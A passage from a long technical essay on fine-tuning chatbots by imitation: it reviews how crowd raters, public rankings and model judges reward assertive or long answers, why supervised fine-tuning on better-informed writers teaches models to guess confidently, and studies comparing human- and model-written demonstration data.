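|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, against a long answer with major errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
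| Short, against a long answer with major errors | 42% | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Short, against a long answer with several minor errors | 41% | 51% | 35% | 32% |

Crowd workers only slightly preferred a correct answer to one full of major errors, and they preferred the flawed answer when the correct one was shorter. The graduates did much better, but their figures are rough because a version could appear in as few as 28 of their comparisons. GPT-4 caught major errors almost every time when the answers were equally long, but it favoured a long answer with several small errors over a short correct one about two times in three.

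Asking only about accuracy, rather than overall quality, helped GPT-4 judge answers but didn't help the workers. In Wu and Aji's study, GPT-4 then rated short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with minor errors at 993. The workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, which is almost the same. Workers who don't check facts can't judge accuracy any better than they judge overall quality.

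Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied tone instead. They gave five models hidden instructions to answer authoritatively, or cautiously as if unfamiliar with the topic, and used other instructions to vary the complexity of the language. Workers from Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, marked errors in the answers. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 more carefully themselves. The table gives the share of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

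| Hidden instruction | Workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the workers found the fewest. Hosking and colleagues explain part of the difference by noting that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false. The researchers knew their own hypothesis and based each percentage on only about 60 answers, so the exact rates are uncertain. But in the assertive answers, the workers reported about one error for every eleven the researchers found, a gap that sampling error is unlikely to explain.

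Carelessness doesn't explain the imitators' high ratings well either. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues mixed in answers that belonged to a different prompt, and workers gave these the lower rating over 97% of the time. They also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer to the wrong question can be true. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form a general impression first and then let it affect their judgment on each specific point. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality score, and refusing a request lowered that score far more than a factual error did.

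Raters' preferences for certain styles are a particular problem when judging imitators, because reinforcement learning on people's rankings had taught ChatGPT to write in ways that raters reward. A model that copies ChatGPT's style benefits from those preferences without having the knowledge that usually came with the style. Hosking and colleagues give preliminary evidence that reinforcement learning on human preferences increases assertiveness more than quality. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained this way, was more assertive than Cohere's 52-billion-parameter model, which had a different kind of preference training. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

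### Correcting a public ranking for style

The most prominent public ranking of chatbots at the time had the same problem. On Chatbot Arena, a website that LMSYS started in 2023, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. A regression then estimates a strength for each model from all the votes. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to that regression:

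$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma \cdot z\right)$$

The function *σ* turns any number into a probability, and *β_A* and *β_B* are the strengths of the two models. *z* lists the differences in style between the two answers, which are their length in tokens and how many headers, bold passages and lists they contain. The regression estimates *γ*, the effect of each difference on the vote. For length, Li and colleagues divide the difference by the combined length of both answers, so 40 tokens against 20 gives 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives only 0.02. With *γ* accounting for style, *β* estimates how a model would do if its answers had the same length and formatting as its opponent's.

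Correcting for length and formatting changed the ranking noticeably. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini, small models that had ranked surprisingly high, fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had a far larger effect than headers, bold text or lists. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes a later version of the correction that also covers emoji and emotional tone.

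Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign lengths at random, so they can't tell whether voters like long answers for their length or because longer answers are often better, for instance by including the working. To the extent that longer answers are better, the correction unfairly lowers the scores of models that write them. The correction also doesn't account for whether an answer is true. It would have removed some of the advantage Vicuna got from its lists and length, but a wrong answer would still win if voters didn't notice the error.

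### Experts, fact-checking and stronger judges

The Berkeley group recommended using subject experts and harder prompts. Crowd workers also seem to be more lenient than experts when judging empathy. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), they gave higher average scores than trained experts on 18 of 21 scales for empathy in written conversations. Their agreement with the experts was low, with a median of 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Empathy has no answer key, so this is only indirect evidence about factual errors.

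People rate more accurately when asked only to check facts. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, 475 Prolific workers with web access judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's assistant, were accurate. Individually, they agreed with high-quality reference labels on 75.1% of the 1,918 sentences, and a majority vote raised this to 80.6%. A model trained to search for evidence and rate each claim scored 87.7%. On the 280 sentences where the model's confidence was lowest, the workers scored 71.3% and the model 60.5%. Using the workers' votes for those sentences and the model's ratings for the rest gave 89.3%.

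The workers who did this kind of checking got through only about 25 sentences an hour. The imitation model's answer about actor-critic methods has eight sentences, so checking it would take one person about 19 minutes and cost nearly $5 at the Berkeley group's rate of pay. Having three raters check one imitation model's answers to all 255 prompts would have cost around $3,600, before fees and without checking ChatGPT's answers. The whole rating study cost about $5,000, so the group couldn't have afforded this for every model they trained.

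Help from a model makes people faster but can make them less careful. In the same study, workers relied too much on the model when they could see its verdict, confidence and explanation. When they saw only the search results and quoted evidence, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%, though this help stopped working once they had more practice. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people checking AI-generated answers against a document. Retrieved passages let them work faster at about the same quality, while a model's explanations made them fast but less accurate.

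Model judges have become much better at spotting wrong answers since 2023. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them. On JudgeBench, where judges choose between two answers, one of them objectively correct, and guessing would score about 50%, GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 66.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scored 96.4%. On MT-Bench, which measures how well judges predict human preferences, the two models scored nearly the same, 83.2% and 84.9%. A 2026 judge would presumably have caught the mistakes about REINFORCE.

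Style still affects these judges, especially when the content of two answers is about equal. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings, lists or other markdown formatting. Four of the five strongly preferred the formatted version. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it more often than the plain one by 76 percentage points, while GPT-4o, the exception, did so by 10. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for the four models. The human sample is tiny, but it suggests that formatting influences model judges more than it influences people.

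Soumik found that Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred answers that he had padded to nearly three times their length. But Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. The results probably differ because Soumik's pairs had equal content, so a small preference for length could decide the verdict. The MT-Bench answers in the other study also differ in quality, which can outweigh that preference.

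The most recent comparison, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), ran the same tests on two older judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Beyond the changes expected from repeating the prompt, swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts, 21% of GPT-4o's and at most 6% of each newer model's. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but the 2026 judges marked padding down, even when it was attached to the better answer. The newer judges were no less sensitive than the older ones to an emotional tone or an invented citation. On questions with a definite answer, where both candidate answers were right but one was clearer, changes in tone and padding lowered the newer judges' accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%. The size of this drop is uncertain because GPT-4-Turbo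 wrote the altered versions and may have made some of them less clear.

*Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) also found that writing style sways model judges of scientific ideas, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that model judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality. Researchers who use a model judge to compare students trained on different datasets therefore risk favoring the dataset whose style the judge prefers.

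### Style as part of the quality

One can object that none of this is a bias, since style is part of what users want. Li and colleagues make this point about their own ranking, noting that human preference also depends on how a model says something. A clear list is easier to use than a block of text. Many requests, such as those for creative writing or an email, also have no facts to get wrong. If Alpaca drafted an email as well as text-davinci-003 did, the tie between them was fair.

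It is reasonable to prefer an answer for its clear layout, since the reader benefits from the layout itself. Preferring an answer because it sounds certain is harder to defend, since people usually take certainty as a sign that the answer is correct and are worse off if it isn't. In the Hosking experiment, the assertive answers were wrong more often than the cautious ones. After training on 20 million tokens, nearly all of the imitation models' answers had an authoritative tone, whether or not the model knew the subject, so readers couldn't use tone to judge which answers to trust.

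A rating study is good evidence of which answers people like on the prompts it covers, given how much reading the raters did. It is a reasonable way to test whether a model follows instructions or to compare drafts of an email, but it is much weaker evidence that two models know the same things. Suppose an imitator makes a factual error in 40% of its answers and ChatGPT in 10%. If raters notice one error in eleven, as the Prolific workers roughly did with assertive answers, they will see errors in 3.6% of the imitator's answers and 0.9% of ChatGPT's. The 30-point gap shrinks to less than 3 points, while chance alone can move a win rate measured on 255 prompts by about 6 points in either direction. More prompts would reduce the chance variation, but the gap raters see would still be under a tenth of the true one.

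## Why copying a better-informed writer can teach a model to guess

Three researchers had already offered an explanation for the Berkeley student models' confident errors. When an example answer states facts that the student model lacks (a knowledge mismatch), the model can't learn to recall them, but it can still learn to write the kind of sentence a better-informed writer would, with the same confidence. This explanation applies whether the better-informed writer is a person or a model.

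### The argument of Gao, Schulman and Goldberg

The earliest version was about human writers. Gao (2021), in *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, considered a model that learns by copying the actions of a person, which is what SFT does with text. Suppose the person acts on some fact *h* that the model cannot see. Gao's footnote writes the model's probability of producing a text *x* as

$$P(x) = \sum_h P(x \mid h)\,P(h)$$

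where *P(h)* is how likely the model thinks each possible value of the fact is. Sampling a text from *P(x)* gives the same result as drawing a value of *h* at random and then writing as if one had observed it. So the model guesses, and then continues with the confidence of someone who knew. Gao was especially worried that this happens silently, since the resulting text has no trace of the guess.

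John Schulman applied the argument to chatbots in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he described a base model as holding a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as teaching it to turn that graph into answers. Suppose a training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and gives the answer "Solo". The example teaches a model that already has that fact to answer from what it knows, but teaches a model that lacks it to guess. Examples with wrong answers can also teach a model to withhold what it knows. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell whether the model has the fact, and Schulman said the same problem arises when another model writes them. He predicted that a small model trained on ChatGPT's output, as in the Alpaca recipe, would make things up more often.

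Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated the argument at more length and limited it to cases where a user wants facts from the model's own memory. It does not apply when the facts are in the prompt, as in summarizing, or when the user wants a story. This limit fits the Berkeley results, where broad imitation helped with summaries but not with trivia. Goldberg added that a student copying GPT's answers may also learn to refuse questions that it could have answered but GPT could not.

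Some readers of Goldberg's post objected that in the InstructGPT paper, the SFT models made things up less often than both GPT-3 and the models trained with reinforcement learning. But that comparison covered tasks such as summarizing, where the facts are in the prompt, so it doesn't test the argument. A second objection, which is harder to answer without experiments, was that the student may simply learn the facts, because SFT raises the probability of text that contains them, which is how pretraining teaches a model new facts.

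### Guessing in proportion to frequency

The loss itself shows what happens to a student that does not learn them. Let *q(y | x)* be the probability that the writer gives answer *y* to prompt *x*. Averaged over the writer's answers, the SFT loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}\left(q \,\|\, p_\theta\right)$$

The entropy, *H(q)*, measures how much the writer's own answers vary, and training the student does not change it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the writer's and is zero only when the two match. Lowering the loss therefore means bringing the student's probabilities closer to the writer's.

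This is harmless if the student holds the same facts. Now take a group *G* of prompts that the student can't tell apart, such as questions about the birthplaces of people whose names mean nothing to it. It has to give the same probabilities for every prompt in the group, and the loss is lowest when these are the average of the writer's:

$$p^*(y) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{x \in G} q(y \mid x)$$

In other words, the student learns how often each answer occurs.

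Suppose the group contains 100 people, of whom 40 were born in Leeds, 30 in Lyon, 20 in Lima and 10 in Osaka. The writer knows where each person was born and always states the right city. The table compares four things the student could do.

| What the student does | Average loss | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names cities in proportion 40/30/20/10 | 1.28 | 30% | 70% | 0% |
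| Names each city equally often | 1.39 | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Says "I don't know" half the time, otherwise 40/30/20/10 | 1.97 | 15% | 35% | 50% |
| Names Leeds 97% of the time, each other city 1% | 2.78 | 39% | 61% | 0% |

Training moves the student toward giving the four birthplaces probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. It then always outputs a birthplace, which is correct 30% of the time. Outputting "I don't know" half the time would halve its false statements but raise its loss by about 50%, because the writer never gave that answer. The student's probabilities are accurate in the sense that it gives Leeds 40% and 40 of the 100 people were born there. But a reader sees only a sentence such as "She was born in Lyon", worded as the writer would have worded it.

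Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call this average a "blind guess" and tested whether Llama 2 7B falls back on it. They first measured how unfamiliar each question was to the base model. In one experiment with MMLU's multiple-choice questions, they chose the training data so that the right answer to an unfamiliar question was always B or C, in equal numbers, while the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over all four letters. The less familiar the subject of a new question, the closer the fine-tuned model's probabilities came to half B and half C. A model trained on evenly spread answers moved toward a quarter for each letter.

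They also trained three models on trivia questions. The first saw the true answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second saw "I don't know" in place of the answers to unfamiliar questions, and it said "I don't know" more often on less familiar test questions. The third saw just as many "I don't know" answers, but on randomly chosen questions, and it refused equally often whether or not a question was familiar. So a student can learn when to refuse, but only if the refusals in its training data are on questions it can't answer.

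The ideal guesser still assigns accurate probabilities, but real models can do worse. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each with six facts such as a birthplace and an employer. The models first learned how common each value was, and their loss settled at the entropy of the answers, the same quantity as the 1.28 above. It stayed there for a time roughly proportional to the number of people, and then the models began to learn about individuals. From then on, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. In the birthplace example, that would mean putting most of the probability on one city for no good reason.

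### Damage to facts the model already had

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that training a model on unfamiliar facts does harm. Goldberg thought a student might just memorize an unfamiliar question with its answer, which would be useless but harmless. The study used a mid-sized version of PaLM 2, a Google base model, and short questions about facts in Wikidata, a public database. The researchers sampled 170 answers per fact from the base model, using ten different prompts, and called the fact unknown if no answer was right. They then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a fall in accuracy meant that the model could no longer give answers it had known.

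The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that stage, but including them lowered it when training continued to 50 passes.

| Training set contains only facts that the base model recalls | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy after 50 passes on facts the base model always recalled |
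|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| Sometimes | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| Rarely | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Never | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes on only facts it did not know, a model missed 44% of the questions that its base model had reliably answered. The best training set consisted of facts that the base model recalled only some of the time. Such examples seem to teach a model to retrieve facts it partly knows, so demonstrations can teach more than style.

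This answers the second objection to Goldberg's post. SFT can teach a model new facts, but it does so slowly and makes the model worse at recalling old ones. The evidence comes from one model answering short questions, and the damage appears only after many passes through the training data. The Berkeley student models saw their data once, so this damage probably wasn't the main reason their Natural Questions scores fell.

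Two explanations fit Gekhman's results. The model may have learned a habit of answering without knowing, as Schulman argued, or the new facts may have overwritten old ones. Gekhman and colleagues favored the habit, partly because accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training set. That fall was only about a third as large as the fall on kinds that were, so overwriting remains a possible explanation.

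In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two by repeating the experiment on newer models, mainly Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba. They measured accuracy on facts the model had known before fine-tuning and that were not in the fine-tuning data. This accuracy peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. It stayed stable when the fine-tuning data held only known facts.

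The group then taught the model up to a million invented facts, each of which placed a made-up location in a real country. Some locations had plausible names, such as "Bergadena", built from pieces of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. The model learned both kinds completely. Its accuracy on real locations fell by 39 points after it learned a million facts with plausible names, but never by more than 4 points with codes, however many facts it learned. Names that mixed real pieces with code caused losses in between. The loss was larger when the model's internal representations of the invented names were more like those of real cities.

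Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. It pairs an internal vector *k* for each subject with an output vector *u* for each answer. To a first approximation, one training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" changes the model's score for answer *y* to a question about Milan by

$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u\rangle \cdot \langle k_{\text{Bergadena}},\; k_{\text{Milan}}\rangle$$

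Here *η* is the size of the training step, *ū* is the average output vector under the model's current prediction, and the angle brackets measure how closely two vectors line up. The step raises the score for Greece, and the overlap between Bergadena and Milan determines how much of that increase carries over to Milan. A random code barely overlaps with Milan, so almost none of the increase carries over.

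This is good evidence that interference causes much of the forgetting, but weaker evidence about guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model used to get the question right. Gao, Schulman and Goldberg were concerned with questions the model could never answer, and Kang's experiments show the predicted behaviour on such questions. A student can have both problems.

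Kaplan's group also fine-tuned the same small model on imitation data, using 15,000 Alpaca examples, and tested it on facts it had known before. Accuracy fell 7.4 points from its peak and ended 2.6 points below the base model's. They limited the damage by adding a loss term that kept the model's probabilities close to those of an earlier copy of itself. With this term, accuracy fell 1.7 points and ended 3.1 points above the base model's, and the answers scored slightly better with a model judge. In the experiment on clean facts, the same method cut the 15-point drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts.

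### Removing the claims that the student can't recall

If the gap in knowledge causes the harm, removing the unfamiliar facts from the example answers should help, even when people wrote them. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Stick to What You Know*, using answers from OpenAssistant, a project in which volunteers wrote demonstrations for a chatbot. In 2023, The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* had presented OpenAssistant as a way out of Schulman's problem, partly because people wrote its data and partly because it planned to add reinforcement learning.

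Becker's group used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, to split the answers in 3,468 English first exchanges into separate claims. For every claim that depended on factual knowledge, GPT-5-mini wrote five questions, and the base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered each one twice. A claim counted as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that agreed with it and no more than two got one that contradicted it. By this test, Qwen knew 79% of the factual claims. The group dropped the unknown ones, about an eighth of all the claims the volunteers had written, and kept every claim that needed no factual knowledge. GPT-5-mini then rewrote the answers without the dropped claims, and replaced an answer with a refusal if too little was left.

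The group fine-tuned one copy of Qwen on the volunteers' original answers and another on the rewritten ones. They asked each for biographies of 500 people and used other models to check every claim against the person's Wikipedia page. The table also includes two older methods they ran, one that trains the model on its own answers to factual questions and one that deletes claims the base model gives a low probability. The counts of unsupported claims can be calculated from the other columns.

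| Training answers | Refusals, of 500 | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' originals | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own answers | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% |
| Low-probability claims deleted | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% |
| Unrecalled claims removed | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% |

Removing the claims that Qwen couldn't recall raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%. But the model refused half the requests and made only about half as many correct claims. For each correct claim it lost, it avoided nearly three unsupported ones. Someone who will check the answers anyway may prefer the model produced by deleting low-probability claims instead, which avoided almost 3,000 unsupported claims and lost only 18 correct ones.

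Becker and colleagues also report a factuality score that counts each refusal as a perfect answer. The model trained on the rewritten answers scores 76.4, and the one trained on the originals scores 34.1. Refusals account for about 50 of the 76.4 points, so the score mostly reflects caution. However, nearly all the refusals were for people about whom the other model had made things up.

In the main comparison, GPT-5-mini had rewritten the better training set, so the two sets differed in wording as well as in facts. A further experiment mostly separated these effects by keeping the prompts and the number of refusals constant and varying only which factual claims the rewritten answers retained. When Qwen knew all of the claims, 51.8% of the claims in its biographies were supported and it refused 214 times. When it knew half, the figures were 39.5% and 13 refusals, and when it knew none, 39.1%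 and 4. The training data contained the same 302 refusals each time, but the model refused often only when the other examples were limited to what it knew. This may be because, as Kang's trivia experiment suggests, unfamiliarity is a poor guide to when to refuse if some unfamiliar questions in the training data come with a refusal and others with a confident answer.

People wrote the answers that taught Qwen to make these unsupported claims. Kang and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia biographies, which people also write. Only 47% of the facts in the model's own biographies were true. So the harm comes from the gap between what the writer knows and what the student knows, and it can occur without any training on ChatGPT's outputs. None of these studies compares human and machine writers whose knowledge exceeds the student's by the same amount, so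 they don't show whether the source of the text adds further harm.

Closing the gap would not remove every error. Even for the most cautious version of Qwen, 44% of claims were unsupported. Some errors also have causes other than missing facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models often confused two similar scientists even when they could answer the relevant questions about each separately.

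### Whether an expert's answers are any safer

If a model learns to guess because the writer knows more than it does, an expert's answers are no safer than ChatGPT's and can be worse. A specialist may know more about her field than ChatGPT does, and letting her look things up widens her gap with the model further. Gekhman and colleagues cite another group's experiment in which a model trained on answers written with the help of retrieved documents was less factual than one trained on answers written without them, although the retrieved text was presumably more accurate.

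An expert's answers are true more often, so the student is less likely to memorize falsehoods, but the length of the answers matters too. The InstructGPT contractors' answers to their own prompts were mostly very short, which left little room for obscure facts. Their brevity may have protected the student more than the fact that people wrote them.

Refusals change the average answer that the student learns to copy. If every unfamiliar birthplace question in the earlier example came with "I don't know", the student would minimize its loss by giving that answer. Gekhman and colleagues tried this by relabelling the unknown facts, which made up half of their training set, with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Across all questions, right answers fell from 43% to 36% and wrong answers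 from 57% to 22%.

In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, filtering out the unfamiliar examples prevented nearly all the damage from long training, without lowering accuracy. They say Meta applied the idea in Llama 3 by keeping its fine-tuning examples in line with what the base model had learned in pretraining.

Both remedies depend on finding out which facts a particular student model has already learned. A dataset cleaned for a 4-billion-parameter model would leave out claims that a larger model could have learned from. The checking also takes a lot of computation. Gekhman's group ran more than 15 million queries to label one set of short questions. Refusals can also spread to requests that need no facts. Becker's most cautious model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, most of them requests for creative writing. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) instead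 keeps the whole answer and adds a penalty for high confidence on the words that carry poorly supported facts. The penalty worked best at low strength.

Reinforcement learning doesn't require finding out in advance what the student knows, because the student writes the answers and the training scores them. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer, took away 3 for a wrong one, and gave 0 for abstaining. If the chance of being right is *p*, an answer earns 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*) points on average, so answering beats abstaining only when *p* is more than 60%. The birthplace guesser would lose 1.5 points per answer, so training would move it toward saying "I don't know". When they also took away 3 points for abstaining, the model guessed.

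A second model usually has to score longer answers, and it can have the same gap in knowledge as the student. Kang's group trained one scorer on answers by GPT-3.5, and it scored unfamiliar claims much too high. They trained another on answers by Llama 2, the base model for both the scorer and the student. This scorer correctly gave unfamiliar claims lower scores, since those answers were mostly wrong. Reinforcement learning raised the share of true facts in biographies from 47% to 53% with the GPT-3.5-trained scorer and to 64% with the Llama-trained scorer.

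Becker and colleagues found a similar improvement in OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published a copy after each stage of training. After SFT, 30.7% of the claims in its biographies were supported. After preference training and reinforcement learning, 51.8% were supported. The model also refused 229 times instead of 9, but still made slightly more correct claims in total. The developers changed several things between stages, so this is weaker evidence than Kang's controlled comparison. Alpaca, Vicuna and GPT4All had only the SFT stage.

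## Human-written against model-written demonstrations for general assistants

The argument about guessing applies to both human and model writers, so it doesn't show which a developer should pay for. The most direct evidence comes from studies that train the same base model separately on each kind of demonstration and compare the resulting assistants on open-ended requests.

Very few of those studies vary only who wrote the answers. Human and model answers also differ in length, in the variety of their prompts, in how carefully they were selected, and in how many the same budget buys. Several results that seem to depend on the writer may instead come from one of these differences.

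### GPT-3 trained on its own answers

In 2022, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 82,439 examples it had written for Self-Instruct. They compared the result with text-davinci-001, an early InstructGPT model, because OpenAI had trained that model by SFT on human demonstrations. On the first test, 119 academic language tasks scored by ROUGE-L overlap with reference answers, GPT-3 scored 6.8 before fine-tuning and 39.9 after, while text-davinci-001 scored 40.8. A version of GPT-3 that the group trained on 50,000 examples from a human-made collection of academic tasks scored 37.9.

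Members of the group then wrote 252 requests of the kind users make and graded the models' answers themselves. When answers with minor flaws counted as acceptable, the self-trained model was five percentage points behind text-davinci-001, which was trained on the work of OpenAI's contractors, and far ahead of the versions trained on academic tasks. It did this even though only 58% of the answers it was trained on were correct. One reason may be that GPT-3 was both teacher and student, so the answers could contain mistakes but could not rely on knowledge that GPT-3 lacked.

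Adding more of this data stopped helping much after about 16,000 instructions, but improving the answers still helped. When text-davinci-003 rewrote the answers to the same prompts, the resulting model did 10% better. The comparison with human demonstrations is less controlled, because OpenAI never published text-davinci-001's training set, which probably differed in size and prompts.

### Twelve datasets on one base model

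Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) ran the broadest of the early comparisons in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. They trained LLaMA 13B separately on twelve public datasets and then on two mixtures. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote one of the datasets, Dolly, from scratch for training assistants, and volunteers did the same for OpenAssistant. The full OpenAssistant collection has 161,443 messages in 66,497 branching conversations, according to *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025). Three more came from academic collections of language tasks with human-written instructions. Models wrote the answers in the other seven.

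The group used six tests: MMLU, benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and code, TyDiQA, and AlpacaEval. TyDiQA has questions in 11 languages, each about a passage that contains the answer. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 open-ended requests with text-davinci-003's, and the model's score is the percentage of comparisons it wins. The table shows some of the results. The answer lengths for the two mixtures are weighted averages calculated from their parts.

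| Training data | Who wrote the answers | Examples | Tokens per answer | MMLU | TyDiQA | AlpacaEval | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 42.3 | 43.2 | – | – |
| Dolly | Databricks staff | 15,011 | 91 | 45.6 | 46.5 | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 34,795 | 213 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 58.1 | 36.9 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 | 65 | 45.0 | 31.1 | 21.9 | 29.0 |
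| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 | 162 | 46.9 | 23.5 | 63.1 | 37.6 |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT and other models | 168,864 | 358 | 49.3 | 30.5 | 70.5 | 42.0 |
| Human mixture | People | about 250,000 | about 69 | 50.2 | 47.0 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Human and GPT mixture | Both | about 491,000 | about 178 | 49.3 | 45.6 | 56.5 | 45.2 |

No dataset scored highest on all six tests. Among the single datasets, the academic collections scored highest on four, including MMLU and TyDiQA, and model-written datasets scored highest on the other two, which tested code and open-ended requests. The mixture of both kinds had the best average.

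Training on the Self-Instruct examples, which had worked well for GPT-3, made LLaMA 13B worse on almost every test. Its MMLU score fell from 42.3 to 30.4, and it won only 5% of its AlpacaEval comparisons. Wang, Ivison and colleagues blame the quality of the answers, which came from a weaker model than those in the other model-written sets.

Adding model-written data to the human mixture raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.0 to 56.5, while the MMLU and TyDiQA scores dropped slightly. The pattern was the same with LLaMA 65B as the base model, where training on ShareGPT gave a win rate of 73.6 against 43.4 for the human mixture, but the MMLU scores were close, at 61.3 for ShareGPT and 60.4 for the human mixture. The group also had 18 raters, all researchers or students with at least a bachelor's degree, judge answers to 332 requests, and their ratings also showed a large gain from the model-written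 data. The group concluded that human-written datasets were lacking by comparison.

That conclusion is too broad. About 80% of the examples in the human mixture came from academic collections, where the answers averaged 31 to 53 tokens and weren't written to show how an assistant should talk. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote theirs for that purpose, and their data alone gave a win rate of 58.1, well above the human mixture that contained it and slightly above the mixture with GPT data. In the Berkeley group's Koala experiment, crowd raters liked a version trained only on ChatGPT's output about as much as, or slightly more than, one also trained on public datasets, some of them human-written. But those public datasets were an assortment, so the result doesn't show what demonstrations written for an assistant would have added.

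*QLoRA* (2023) reported a stronger result for the volunteers' data. Guanaco 65B, a model fine-tuned on a version of OpenAssistant, was the best open chatbot in the paper's tests and reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score. That ratio has the same weakness as Vicuna's 90%, and many of the models' confidence intervals overlapped. But Guanaco 7B beat Alpaca 13B by nearly 20 percentage points. OpenAssistant's rules forbade contributors to use GPT models, and Guanaco was the only top model in the comparison not trained on proprietary data.

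### Answer length, the teacher and the prompts

Some pairs of rows in the table differ in fewer ways. GPT4-Alpaca uses Alpaca's instructions but has GPT-4 answer them, so only the teacher differs. The stronger teacher raised the win rate by 41 points, from 21.9 to 63.1. GPT4-Alpaca was only 5 points ahead of OpenAssistant, while the two human-written sets, Dolly and OpenAssistant, were 44 points apart. So on this test, which people or which model wrote the answers mattered far more than whether the writer was human.

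GPT-4's answers were also two and a half times as long as text-davinci-003's, which makes the gain hard to interpret. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a student's win rate and the average number of unique tokens in its answers. The length of the training answers also correlates with the win rate, at about 0.91 across the twelve datasets. Model judges of that period tended to rate longer answers higher, so this bias probably explains part of the difference between datasets. With GPT-4 as the judge, a 7B model trained on the full mixture had a higher win rate than a 65B model trained on human data, 48.6 against 43.4. But when the 18 raters judged whether each answer was acceptable on its own, they accepted more of the 65B model's answers.

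Safety results varied just as much among human-written sets, so knowing that people wrote a dataset would not help a developer predict them. On prompts designed to draw out hate speech, the LLaMA 13B model trained on Dolly produced toxic text 78.9% of the time, and the one trained on OpenAssistant did so 5.2% of the time. Among model-written sets, the figures were 58.1% for Alpaca and 1.2% for GPT4-Alpaca.

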